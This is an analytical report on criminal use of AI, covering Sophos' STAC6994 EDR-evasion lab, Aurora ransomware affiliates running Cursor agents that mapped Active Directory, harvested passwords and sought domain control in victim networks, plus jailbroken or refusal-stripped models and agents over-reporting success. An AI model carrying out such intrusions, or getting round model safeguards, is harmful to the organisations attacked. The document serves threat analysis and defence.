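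The slowdown result is now out of date, because both the tools and the way people use them have changed. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Those who had also taken part in the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were 4% faster. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect, and METR thinks both are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason, so METR was missing many of the tasks on which AI helped most. It had also become harder to measure how long tasks took, because developers worked on other things while their agents ran.

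METR then estimated how long finished work would have taken without AI, which is closer to what Sophos must have done. METR (2026) used a language model to make these estimates for 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its own technical staff. The estimated speed-up ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times, depending on the person. Cutting three weeks to three days is a sevenfold speed-up, so Sophos' claim is well within this range.

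METR treats its figures as a soft upper bound, for reasons that apply to Sophos too. People use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In a small sample from one employee, such jobs made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The STAC6994 operator may likewise have tested 70 techniques only because the agents made it easy. The model making METR's estimates also tended to assume that a task had succeeded unless the user objected. Believing the STAC6994 agents' reports of success would be a similar mistake. Specialists also do their own work faster than a generic experienced programmer would, so a criminal who writes evasion tools for a living might have needed less time than the developer Sophos imagined.

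One of METR's findings, however, makes a large saving more plausible. The employee with the largest savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR thinks its original trial, in which people did one task at a time, may have understated how much AI can help someone who works this way. The STAC6994 operator had about a dozen agents and tested on several machines in parallel, and a large saving is most believable with that kind of setup.

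Estimates of AI's benefit also depend on whether they measure speed or value. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Some of the time saved had gone into nonessential work. These figures were again self-reported, and METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates.

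METR's more recent work leaves little doubt that AI can speed up technical work considerably. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated AI research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. This estimate covers a whole company's progress, so it doesn't measure the speedup on a single malware project, but it does mean that the 2025 slowdown is out-of-date evidence against Sophos' claim.

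### From faster tools to faster attacks

Even if the agents did turn weeks into days, the whole attack would speed up by less. In a hypothetical 30-day operation, the attacker spends 15 days building and testing tools, then 15 days getting into a network, exploring it, stealing data and encrypting files. If AI makes the building and testing five times faster, the first 15 days become three. The other 15 stay the same, so the operation takes 18 days instead of 30, which is about 1.67 times faster.

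The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

In this formula, p is the share of the original time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. In the example, p is 0.5 and s is 5. Even if the agents could build the tools instantly, the operation would still take 15 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 2 as long as the rest stayed the same. METR makes the same point about office work. A researcher who codes for four hours at four times the usual speed, then spends four hours in meetings, gets 2.5 times as much done, not four times.

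AI may also shorten the second half. If three of those 15 days were spent on Active Directory reconnaissance, and an agent did it in three hours as in the OpenClaw test, the hypothetical operation would fall from 18 days to about 15. The overall speed-up would then be almost twofold.

The sum changes again when an attacker uses the same tools on many victims. Suppose the attacker in the example has ten victims and attacks them one after another, spending 15 days on each. The result depends on how often the tools need replacing:

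| Hypothetical plan for ten victims | Days without AI | Days with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of tools for all ten | 165 | 153 | 1.08 |
| New tools after every two victims | 225 | 165 | 1.36 |
| New tools for every victim | 300 | 180 | 1.67 |

An attacker who uses one set of tools for every victim saves 12 days in total, or little more than a day per victim. Faster development matters most when security companies quickly learn to block each version. An attacker who needs 15 days to replace a blocked tool might keep using an old one, while one who needs three days can build a new version for each victim. This is the strongest case for taking Sophos' claim seriously, but it depends on the new versions working, so the problem with the agents' success reports applies here too.

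The table also assumes that one person does everything in turn. If a developer supplies ten associates who are waiting for the same tool, saving 12 days of development lets all ten start 12 days earlier. But if the associates can keep using the old tool in the meantime, faster development may not change their schedule.

Criminals were sharing such tools before they had AI agents to build them. In 2024, Sophos described EDRKillShifter, a program for shutting down EDR, and judged with moderate confidence that several attackers were using it. A similar earlier program, AuKill, was sold in criminal marketplaces. In the incident Sophos investigated, EDRKillShifter failed to shut down Sophos' software. Criminals now appear to be sharing AI-assisted tools too. Sophos' CTU assesses with high confidence that GOLD OGRE, the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware, gave its associates technology similar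 to what it had used for its own EDR tests, as Help Net Security reported in November.

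## Who ran the operation, and what did they do next?

The operator behind STAC6994 probably belonged to or worked with GOLD OGRE, Sophos' name for the group behind the Aurora ransomware (also written Aur0ra). This link is an inference from similarities between the two cases. The evidence of how Aurora's attackers used AI is much stronger. From April 2026 at the latest, they gave AI agents logins to companies' networks and had them explore the networks, collect passwords and seek higher privileges. People still obtained the initial access and deployed the ransomware.

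### Was it GOLD OGRE?

In June, Sophos linked the lab to real ransomware attacks but withheld the group's name because investigations were open. The July report did not name the group either. Pilling told Help Net Security that the group's victims included organisations in the United States. Sophos may have been protecting victims, or inquiries into other members of the group. It can't have been trying to hide the discovery from the operator, who would have recognised their own lab from the June post.

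Sophos' findings on GOLD OGRE came later, and Help Net Security covered them on 2 November. The CTU's high-confidence finding that the group tested its tools against EDR with AI, then shared similar technology with its associates, sounds a lot like STAC6994. But Help Net Security's article does not mention STAC6994. The case for a match rests on these similarities:

- Both operations used AI to test tools against EDR products.
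- Both worked in Cursor with Anthropic's models, and both described their work as a red-team exercise.
- Many of the lab's scripts were in Russian. GOLD OGRE's operators wrote instructions to their agents in Russian, and their logs contain slips typed on a Cyrillic keyboard.
- Both operations involved ransomware, at about the same time. Sophos found the lab in May, and OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* dates Aurora's activity from roughly April.
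- Sophos writes that GOLD OGRE moved from building tools to breaking into networks, so the group had a development phase.

Most of these similarities are weak evidence on their own. Cursor and Claude are popular with programmers, a lot of ransomware comes from Russian speakers, and a red-team exercise is an obvious excuse. The EDR testing is stronger evidence, because Sophos has described few criminals who used AI in this way. The same Sophos team also investigated both cases, and the STAC6994 repository would help explain its high confidence about GOLD OGRE's testing.

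The lab, however, used the attack frameworks Cobalt Strike and Sliver, while CloudSEK (2026), a security company based in Singapore, found a different framework, Metasploit, in one Aurora attacker's files. Its inventory lists no tool for EDR evasion, which is slightly surprising if GOLD OGRE was giving such tools to its associates. The attacker may have kept them elsewhere or not needed them. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) describes another Aurora attack, in which the intruders obtained administrator accounts and used them to switch off Microsoft Defender.

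These differences do not rule out a match, since associates of a ransomware group often choose their own tools. But the two sets of files, as Sophos and CloudSEK describe them, share only widely used programs such as BloodHound. A server address or an unusual piece of code found in both would be much stronger evidence.

### The server that Aurora left open

The most detailed evidence about Aurora comes from a Linux machine whose contents one of its attackers mistakenly left on the internet without a password. CloudSEK and the Israeli company Gambit Security each published an analysis on 27 August, and both apparently worked from this machine. CloudSEK had delayed its report so that victims could be notified.

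The machine held stolen passwords, a record of the commands the attacker had typed, chat logs from Cursor and the Aurora ransomware itself. CloudSEK concluded with high confidence that the owner was a Russian-speaking affiliate, meaning a criminal who carries out attacks with ransomware that someone else develops. It ruled out a broker who breaks into networks and sells the access, because the files covered the whole attack, from stealing passwords to preparing the ransomware. The affiliate also avoided every target in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, as Russian-speaking ransomware groups commonly do.

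Aurora's affiliates seem to have been well paid. CloudSEK recovered a key from the ransomware and used it to open the record of a ransom negotiation. It traced the payment with TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency analysis company, and together they identified two confirmed ransom payments and two probable ones. According to The Hacker News, affiliates kept 54% to 79% of a ransom, and the group's administrators took the rest. CloudSEK learned from its contacts that affiliates and administrators negotiate the split for each victim.

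This arrangement makes it harder to tell who ran the lab. GOLD OGRE's core members could have built it to supply affiliates, or an affiliate could have built it for their own attacks. Sophos says the operator used the lab's output to deploy ransomware, but either could still be true because core members may carry out attacks too.

### What the agents did in victims' networks

Sophos recovered files from GOLD OGRE's use of Cursor in late August. The files show that the attackers gave an agent a target, an objective, a login to the victim's virtual private network (VPN) and a proxy for its traffic. A VPN lets staff connect to their company's network from outside, so an intruder with a stolen login can connect too.

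The agent then mapped the network and its Active Directory. It searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and used any it found to move to other machines. In some networks, the agents gained control of the domain, the group of accounts and computers that Active Directory manages. An attacker with that control can usually create accounts, turn off security software and send a program to every computer at once, which leaves little to do before stealing the data and launching the ransomware.

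During this exploration, the operators told the agent to give up a conspicuous method and look for quieter ones. They also asked it to find the victim's backup servers, storage devices and virtualisation systems, which run virtual machines. Backups let a victim recover without paying, and an attacker who controls a virtualisation server can lock many virtual machines at once. The Linux version of Aurora's ransomware shuts down every virtual machine on a server before encrypting it. A person launched the ransomware after the agents had helped choose where it would do the most damage.

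Gambit had the chats themselves. In the Reuters story *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies*, Satter (2026) reports that the agent carried out hundreds of malicious operations across 28 chat sessions. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CloudSEK found that Cursor had also written a complete plan, in Russian, for abusing the part of Active Directory that issues digital certificates. Computers accept these as proof of identity, so an attacker who obtains certain certificates can pose as an administrator.

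Sophos found that people kept control of the break-in, though the agent took some part in it. In the logs that Reuters read, the agent reported that it had connected to an Argentine company's VPN. People had obtained the login it used. Attackers could get such access by quite ordinary means. In the attack in which the intruders switched off Defender, they first flooded employees' inboxes with email, then phoned them, posing as the IT help desk, and offered to fix the problem.

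### How well did the agents work?

Infosecurity Magazine's article on Gambit's analysis notes that the agent did not always achieve its objectives. CloudSEK describes the chats as unusually sustained exchanges between attacker and agent, which fits poorly with Sophos' finding that agents moved through networks with little human input.

Both descriptions could be right. With hundreds of operations in 28 sessions, an operator could type a short objective, let the agent run a series of commands and step in when it got stuck. The operator would then give little input for each command but still supervise the whole attack fairly closely. Sophos may also have seen more capable agents. Its files include work by models from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot and by Cursor's own Composer model, whereas Gambit's chats used one Claude model and ended in May.

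Some failures were not the agent's fault. In one network, a problem in the attacker's own setup blocked an attempt to abuse certificates. The attacker also failed to get into another target, which a different ransomware group had attacked about a year earlier. Human intruders often fail too, and neither CloudSEK nor Gambit had a comparable record of the same attacker working without AI.

Gambit's director of threat intelligence, Eyal Sela, told Reuters that Cursor probably made the attackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster" because it let them skip manual work. This is also an expert's guess, but Sela had read the chats. His estimate is far smaller than the speed-up implied by "weeks to days", which is at least 2.3-fold. The two estimates cover different work, and AI would plausibly save more time in a lab, where an agent can run tests in parallel and start again after every failure.

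Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins. CloudSEK's account suggests this attacker could manage without it. The attacker ran the same searches in the same order against each victim and named the output files the same way. They wrote some of their own attack scripts and kept a private library of add-ons, with documentation in Russian. Like the STAC6994 operator, this attacker was already quite skilled.

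### How many victims?

Published figures for Aurora's victims range from three to 33, mainly because researchers counted different things:

| Source | What the figure counts | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambit, in OODA Loop | Organisations on which the attacker used the Cursor agent | 10 | 8 April to 21 May |
| Reuters, in Satter | Companies in those chats with a confirmed breach | At least 7 | 8 April to 21 May |
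| CloudSEK | Organisations that one affiliate compromised | More than 20 | April to July |
| CloudSEK | Those with domain-level or interactive access | 17 | April to July |
| CloudSEK | Those later named on Aurora's leak site | 4 | By 27 August |
| Sophos, in Help Net Security | Networks where agents gained control of the domain and whose owners Aurora later named | 3 | By early November |
| Ransomware.live, in The Hacker News | All Aurora victims on a public tracker | 33 | By 31 August |

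Gambit's count of ten victims and CloudSEK's count of twenty or more are consistent if Gambit counted only the organisations that appear in the chats. More than half of CloudSEK's victims would then have no agent chat on record, though the attacker could have deleted some chats or used other tools. CloudSEK also seems to use "compromised" loosely, since for a few organisations it records only that the attacker had confirmed a stolen login worked. Its figure of 17 is therefore a better count of the networks the attacker got into.

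Reuters identified six of the companies from the chats. They include a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a Scottish agency that certifies helicopter landing sites and a Louisiana title insurer, which Aurora later named on its leak site. Reuters could not tell whether every breach led to stolen data and a ransom demand.

The leak site gives an incomplete picture because ransomware groups mostly use such sites to shame victims who have not paid, so a victim that pays promptly may never appear. Four of the affiliate's known victims, about one in five, appeared there, and Sophos' three may be among them. Those four are only about one in eight of the 33 victims on the public tracker, so the open server provides little direct evidence of how Aurora's other affiliates worked. The main reason to think that some of them also used AI is Sophos' finding that the group shared its technology.

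Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agent's activity ended on 26 May, while Reuters and OODA Loop give 21 May. The earlier date is probably right, because Reuters read parts of the logs itself and OODA Loop says they cover six weeks, almost exactly the time from 8 April to 21 May. However, CloudSEK places the attacker's use of Cursor in "the final weeks" of a record that runs to July. There may have been later chats that Gambit did not analyse, or CloudSEK may have described the timing loosely. CloudSEK also writes that the attacker was relying on AI more and more, but if the chats stopped in May and the attacks went on until July, the attacker may have been relying on it less.

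### From building tools to breaking in

The published dates do not show that GOLD OGRE stopped building tools before it began intrusions, although Sophos describes it as moving from one to the other. An agent was already working in victims' networks on 8 April, weeks before Sophos found the STAC6994 lab, which was still producing malicious programs in May. If the same group ran both the agent and the lab, it was probably doing both kinds of work at once, perhaps through different people.

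The clearest technical change is in how the attackers explored Active Directory. The STAC6994 panel chose each step from a prewritten list. In the Aurora intrusions, a language model chose each step based on the results so far, so the attackers now depended on AI companies during the attack itself.

The victims may not have been able to see that dependence. The Cursor logs were on the attacker's own machine, and all traffic to victims went through rented relays. A victim would probably have seen familiar hacking tools connecting from an unfamiliar address, and no traffic to an AI company.

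Mistakes also became riskier. An operator whose payload fails in a lab can wipe the virtual machine and try again, but a failed command in a victim's network can alert an analyst. The instruction to use quieter methods suggests that the operators were worried about this.

An agent's work is easier to check in a real network, where an attacker can try a stolen password and see whether it opens an account. The STAC6994 agents, by contrast, could report that a payload had escaped detection when it had not, and the error might go unnoticed for days. Agents in a real network could still be overconfident. In one chat, the agent recommended an attack on a German manufacturer and rated its chance of success as very high, but Reuters does not report whether the attack worked.

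The most important difference for victims is that AI was now saving time after the break-in, when they still had a chance to stop the attack. In the earlier hypothetical example, AI cut tool development from 15 days to three but left the 15-day intrusion unchanged. If the intrusion also became 30 to 50% faster, it would take between 10 and 11.5 days. The whole operation would then be about 2.1 to 2.3 times as fast as it was without AI, and the victim would have 3.5 to 5 fewer days to react. In CloudSEK's records, the time between access and a leak-site listing ranged from barely two weeks to no more than a couple of months. The records do not show how long the same attacks would have taken without AI.

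These intrusions also rank higher than STAC6994 on Sophos' scale of autonomy. In the middle stage of GOLD OGRE's attacks, people set the goal and agents carried out most of the steps, which comes close to Sophos' definition of an AI-orchestrated attack. The attacks as a whole do not come close to that definition, because people handled the beginning and the end. Sophos labels its diagram of the process "AI-assisted".

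In *Ransomware : comment Aurora met à profit l'IA*, Marchive (2026) also describes Aurora as combining standard ransomware methods with AI agents. Sophos considers it highly likely that other ransomware groups will do the same. That forecast seems reasonable because the agents did useful work with a commercial coding assistant and models that anyone could buy.

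## How common is AI in cybercrime, and how can anyone tell?

No one has a reliable figure for how common AI is in cybercrime. Investigators have proved its use in a small number of cases, usually because an attacker was careless or an AI company checked its own records. Criminals almost certainly use it more often than that, because security products record what a program does, which can be the same whether a person or a model wrote it. There is better evidence about attacks that AI carries out with little human help, which do happen but still seem to be rare.

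As Sophos concedes in the July report, it could prove AI use in STAC6994 only because the operator left the development files behind.

In August, Sophos published the closest thing it has to a count. Analysts had tagged 86 cases for AI involvement between July 2025 and June 2026, and researchers reviewed each one. In 27 cases, an AI-related keyword had only come up in passing. In another 25, a developer's harmless AI tools had set off an alert. That left 34 real attacks, to which Sophos added four that its analysts had found in other investigations. In 35 of these 38 cases, attackers exploited AI products or their brands, mostly by offering fake copies of popular software such as Claude. Attackers used AI themselves in only three: STAC6994, the remote-control program whose history listed a "claude" account, and a ransomware attack in which the evidence is circumstantial.

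All three were among the four cases that Sophos added later, so the tags had not identified any attacker using AI. This is good evidence for Sophos' view that such use is hard to see, and it makes three a poor guide to the real number. Sophos has no way to tell whether the share of AI-assisted cases in which attackers leave proof is closer to one in ten, which would imply about 30 cases, or one in 500, which would imply 1,500.

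### Files the attacker left behind

An attacker's own files are the strongest evidence, because they can show what the attacker asked a model to do, what the model produced and how the attacker used it. STAC6994 is one example. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes another in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control the traffic entering and leaving a network.

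The attacker had stored source code, victims' settings and AI-written attack plans on a server that anyone could reach. Amazon's researchers could see that the attacker used models from at least two companies. One model wrote most of the tools and plans, and the other helped when the attacker was stuck inside a particular network. Once, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked for a plan to break into more machines.

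A request like that shows clearly that the attacker used AI, and for what. Files are less reliable evidence of how well the AI performed. The FortiGate plans included expected success rates, but these were only a model's guesses, and the STAC6994 agents recorded successes that the test output did not necessarily support.

Recovered files are also subject to selection bias, because investigators get them mainly from attackers who make mistakes. The STAC6994 operator let a test machine report to Sophos, while VoidLink's developer and one of Aurora's affiliates each left a server open. More careful criminals might be using AI more skilfully, or might avoid it because they don't trust an AI company with their plans. Either way, the known cases probably make criminals who use AI look clumsier than they are.

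### An AI company's own logs

An AI company can see the user's instructions, the model's answers and often the results of commands that an agent ran, which victims cannot see. Anthropic used its own records for its November 2025 account of GTG-1002, its label for the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, which would have been nearly impossible to estimate from the victims' networks alone.

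Anthropic also reported failures. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) notes that Claude's hallucinations made the attackers less effective, and cites Anthropic's analysis as a more rigorous alternative to the security industry's usual claims about AI.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account, because the company holds the logs and decides what to publish. It has an interest in looking vigilant, and perhaps in making its model look capable. The figure of 80 to 90% for AI's share of the work also depends on how one counts. A person who chooses the targets and approves a few major steps does a small share of the work but makes the most important decisions.

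A provider's logs also cover only its own models. GOLD OGRE used models from several companies, so each company would have seen only part of what the group did. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves nothing in any provider's logs. At least one ransomware group, The Gentlemen, has shown interest in doing this. According to Sophos, someone in leaked chats from April 2026 promoted a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 to the group's members. The model's parameters had been edited so that it would no longer refuse requests.

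### Malware that contacts a model

Some malware sends requests to a model while it is running, and analysts can find those requests in the program or in network traffic. LameHug, for example, requested its commands from a version of Qwen on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such requests make the use of AI about as certain as it can be without the attacker's own files. Ukraine's computer emergency response team is less sure that APT28 was the group using LameHug.

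Finding such a program does not prove that a criminal made it. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. Sophos now describes PromptLock as most likely an academic proof of concept, and Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* traces it to researchers at New York University. They had calculated that a complete attack would use about 23,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, at a cost of roughly 70 cents. PromptLock did use a language model, as ESET said, but its discovery was not evidence that ransomware groups had begun to use such programs.

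The same malware can also be counted twice. Sophos lists LameHug in one part of its July report and PROMPTSTEAL, a name used by Mandiant, in another. They appear to be the same malware, since both query an AI model and both have been linked to APT28. Mandiant's other example, PROMPTFLUX, was experimental. Fewer such programs have therefore been confirmed in real attacks by criminals or spies than the number of names suggests. By August, Sophos had not confirmed any in its own customers' data.

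This kind of evidence also doesn't cover attackers who use AI only for preparation. The STAC6994 operator's malware did not contact a model, so analysts who had only the finished programs would have found no such evidence.

### Behaviour during the attack

Without files or logs, investigators have to infer AI use from how the attacker behaves. Baciu did this for the security company Bitdefender in *3AM Hits European Schools*, after an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group attacked a group of British schools in September 2026. Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's machine, so much of his case depends on timing.

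On 13 September, the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker tried a version with one small change after another 49 seconds, then a complete rewrite for a different Windows tool 47 seconds after that. Across nine retries, the delay was between 40 and 101 seconds, whatever the size of the change. A person can repeat a command almost instantly but usually needs much longer to rewrite one.

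Baciu thinks a model was reading each result and writing the next attempt. Before that run of retries, the gaps between commands were two to sixteen minutes, which he takes as a sign that a person was reading the output and choosing the next step. The attacker also used the wrong port and login method to contact the schools' backup software, as a model might if it wrote the commands without checking the manual.

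This is fairly convincing, though nine retries are not many. Malware that checks for commands at intervals could delay each one, whoever wrote it, and people get ports wrong too. Baciu allows that a person may have been copying text between the victim's network and a model, which would still be AI use, though less automated.

The security company Huntress also saw the attack and came to a similar conclusion. It told ITPro that it had observed the same methods in "a number of" ransomware intrusions in 2026 (*Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*). Huntress did not say how many there were or how it had identified them.

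Behavioural evidence is much weaker when investigators rely on style. In the third case in which Sophos thinks an attacker used AI, the intruder entered through a SonicWall remote-access device and ran scripts with tidy comments explaining each step. The intruder also created dummy files in several formats to test whether they could write to the disk, which Sophos considered unusually methodical for a person. The ransomware then encrypted its own ransom note, making it unreadable to the victim, and Sophos thought this clumsiness might also be a sign of AI. But if both careful and careless work can be treated as signs of AI, almost any attack could look AI-assisted. Sophos rightly warns that the evidence does not prove a model wrote the ransomware.

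Even a good test of style would produce many false alarms if AI use were uncommon. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 attacks use AI, and that a certain style of code appears in 90% of those attacks and 10% of the others. Investigators would find it in 45 attacks that used AI and 95 that did not. If they treated the style as proof of AI use, they would be wrong about two times out of three. They could just as easily miss AI use, because an attacker can delete the comments in the code or ask a model not to write any.

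### What victims believe

The highest figure comes from the weakest evidence, a 2026 survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries by the security company Semperis. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covers the survey. The 84% is the share of surveyed victims who reported that attackers had used AI, not the share of attacks, although CBS News also writes that AI has been part of "more than eight out of 10 attacks".

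These shares can be very different, because 69% of the victims had suffered more than one successful attack in a year. Suppose that of 100 victims, 69 suffered two attacks and 31 suffered one, for a total of 169 attacks. If 84 of the victims each had one attack that involved AI, then AI was involved in about half of the attacks. The share would be lower if some victims had suffered three or more.

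CBS News also does not report what evidence the respondents had that attackers used AI, which Sophos' professional investigators can rarely prove. Some may have had good evidence, such as a cloned voice on a recorded call. Others may have assumed that a well-written phishing email came from a chatbot. The survey measures what respondents believe, so it cannot show how often attackers use AI.

In 2025, researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and executives from the company Safe Security published a similar figure, linking about 81% of recorded ransomware events to AI. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after security experts criticized its lack of evidence, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Dupont and colleagues cite the episode as an example of how the industry exaggerates threats to sell products. The similarity between the old and new figures doesn't make either more credible,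 because neither comes from a count of attacks in which AI use was confirmed.

### Was STAC6994 one of the first provable cases?

In its press release, Sophos calls STAC6994 "one of the first provable demonstrations" of attackers using AI to drive their operations. This is generous, because Sophos found the STAC6994 lab in May 2026. By then, Ukraine's response team had described LameHug (2025), Anthropic had published its account of GTG-1002 (November 2025), and VoidLink's development files had become public.

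The FortiGate campaign is the most awkward comparison for Sophos. Amazon published its account in February, based on the same kind of evidence: files from a financially motivated, Russian-speaking attacker. Those files also covered AI use during break-ins, while the STAC6994 files mainly concern preparation. If "driving operations" means helping to carry out attacks, Amazon had better evidence earlier than Sophos did.

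It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that STAC6994 may be one of the first public cases in which investigators recovered a ransomware operator's laboratory for testing evasion tools with AI agents. Peterson's statement in the release that "we have observed" such use for the first time is also easier to defend, because it covers only Sophos' own experience. But its accuracy depends on whether Sophos found STAC6994 before it found the remote-control program that a developer had built with Claude. Both cases came from the same twelve months of investigations, and Sophos has not said which it discovered first.

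### What criminals tell one another

Researchers can also study AI use by reading criminal forums, where people discuss, buy and sell tools without knowing they are being observed. Sophos has published three studies of these discussions, in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

For Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, researchers read four prominent forums in 2023. Two had fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a similar period. Many users thought ChatGPT was overrated and unsuitable for writing malware. The researchers found ten products that claimed to be criminal or hacking versions of ChatGPT, including WormGPT, which some users called a scam. When WormGPT's developers closed it, they admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that a well-known jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) could give similar or better results.

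Sophos' 2025 follow-up, *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, found that a handful of criminals had added AI to their tools for sending spam and researching targets, but interest was still modest. One leading Russian-language forum had fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year, compared with more than 600 threads in the section where criminals trade access to companies' networks. The researchers saw only three new criminal versions of ChatGPT. Forum users also mocked one another for posting text or code that looked AI-generated.

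Sophos' 2026 study, *AI in the underground*, describes a more active market. The company's Counter Threat Unit reports that sellers were offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through resold API keys, the codes that let a program use an online service. Since January, several known recruiters had advertised for prompt engineers, people skilled at getting useful results from AI models. Sellers also promoted tools as "AI-enabled", including a version of Cobalt Strike that could connect to Claude.

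Sophos did not test these products, and some of the claims look poorly supported. A forum administrator advertised PolyEngine, a tool for disguising malware, and credited Claude Code with improving it. The advertisement was almost identical to a post on X from the day before, which linked to a public code repository. The administrator may have copied both the tool and the advertisement. Many users also remained doubtful. Some told people to rely on their own skills, and others worried that AI would take away paid work writing malware.

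The three studies suggest growing interest in AI, but they don't measure how fast it grew, because only the first two include post counts. The Counter Threat Unit did the third study, another Sophos team did the first two, and the studies didn't all cover the same forums. Some of the apparent change could come from these differences.

Academic researchers are similarly cautious. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of criminal forums and chat channels. They found that AI had caused real disruption mainly in activities criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and some romance scams. In technical crime, people who could already program used AI to check for errors or find code they would once have copied from a website.

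Beginners got surprisingly little from AI coding tools. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the criminal market, where beginners can already buy or download working scripts or pay for an attack as a service, so they mostly don't need a chatbot to help them write their own. Many also join forums for company and status, which a chatbot is less able to provide. This gives reason to doubt Sophos' claim that AI agents lower the barrier to entry, at least for the ordinary forum user. However, the study leaves out organised crime groups and states, so it offers little evidence about professional operators such as the one behind STAC6994.

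Dupont and colleagues studied a smaller set of conversations more closely. A search tool returned 12,707 threads from the first seven months of 2025, and the researchers kept 163 relevant conversations involving 1,661 people across 21 forums. They found growing curiosity about AI, along with doubts about whether it worked and fears that it would expose criminals to the police or damage their business. Many supposedly criminal AI products just resold access to a mainstream model with a jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*.

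One of this study's three authors works for Flare Systems, the company that supplied the data, so the study is not fully independent of the security industry. It also can't show how common AI use was, because the researchers chose conversations about AI. The conversations ended months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the model that coordinated the STAC6994 agents.

All forum research is also limited because sellers exaggerate, beginners talk about attacks more than they carry them out, and attackers with a method that works have good reason to keep quiet about it. Such research may therefore overstate how well AI works for the people who advertise it and miss the people who use it best.

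### How much is out of sight?

Sophos is very likely right that more attacks use AI than can be proven to, given that its own tags missed all three of its cases. The claim is hard to test, though, and it is convenient for a company that sells protection.

Other security companies sound more cautious. Sophos cites GuidePoint's 2026 ransomware report, which concludes that fears of criminals deploying fully autonomous "ransom-bots" are overblown. GuidePoint describes AI use among less mature attackers as rudimentary. Recorded Future rates AI malware on a maturity scale and places most of what it has seen in the lowest three levels: experimenting, adopting and optimising. It found no confirmed malware that carried its own model and ran it on a victim's computer.

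These views mostly fit together because they are about different questions. Sophos estimates how often attackers get any help from AI, while GuidePoint and Recorded Future mainly assess how advanced that help is and how much the AI does alone. A criminal who asks a chatbot to repair a script adds to the hidden AI use that Sophos is estimating but is no closer to running an autonomous attack. Thousands of criminals could be doing this, and both cautious assessments could still be right. Sophos agrees that nobody has confirmed fully autonomous campaigns at scale.

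The total number of AI-assisted attacks will become less informative as AI spreads through ordinary software. If most programmers use coding assistants, most malware authors probably will too, and almost every attack will count as "AI-assisted." It would be more useful to know how many attackers let a model choose commands inside a victim's network, or how many rely on AI for work they could not do themselves.

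Regular measurements would help even if the true total stayed unknown. Sophos could repeat its twelve-month review with the same definitions and the same effort to find hidden cases, so that a rise from three cases to thirty would point to a real increase. Dupont told Help Net Security that defenders could also track how often AI claims appear in underground sales listings. Those counts would measure advertising, but they could give an early sign of wider adoption.

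### Do the FortiGate and JADEPUFFER cases change the cautious view?

Both cases show that AI can do more for criminals than the cautious assessments might suggest, but they are much weaker evidence that autonomous attacks are common.

The FortiGate campaign compromised nearly 16 firewalls a day on average, though some organisations had several of the affected devices. The attacker got in by trying common passwords on login pages that were open to the internet and required only a password. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited flaws in the firewalls themselves. Criminals were scanning the internet for weak passwords long before language models existed, so AI does not account for all 600 compromised firewalls.

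AI seems to have mattered more after the attacker got in. AWS rates the attacker's own technical skill as low to medium, yet the attacker had a large collection of custom tools and took complete sets of account passwords from several organisations' Active Directory systems. Amazon's researchers think this scale would once have required a larger and more skilled team. They had no similar attacker without AI to compare against, so this is an informed guess, much like Sophos' "weeks". The case is better evidence than STAC6994 that AI can help less skilled criminals, but it fits poorly with what Hughes and colleagues found on the forums. The difference may be that this attacker, unlike many beginners, was persistent and already knew how to run standard hacking tools.

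The attacker's notes also record repeated failures. When a system was properly updated or a standard method did not work, the attacker could not adapt the AI's plan and usually moved on to an easier target. A person still chose what to ask the AI and what to do with its answers. The campaign therefore fits GuidePoint's description of rudimentary use fairly well, but it shows that such use can harm many organisations when their defences are weak.

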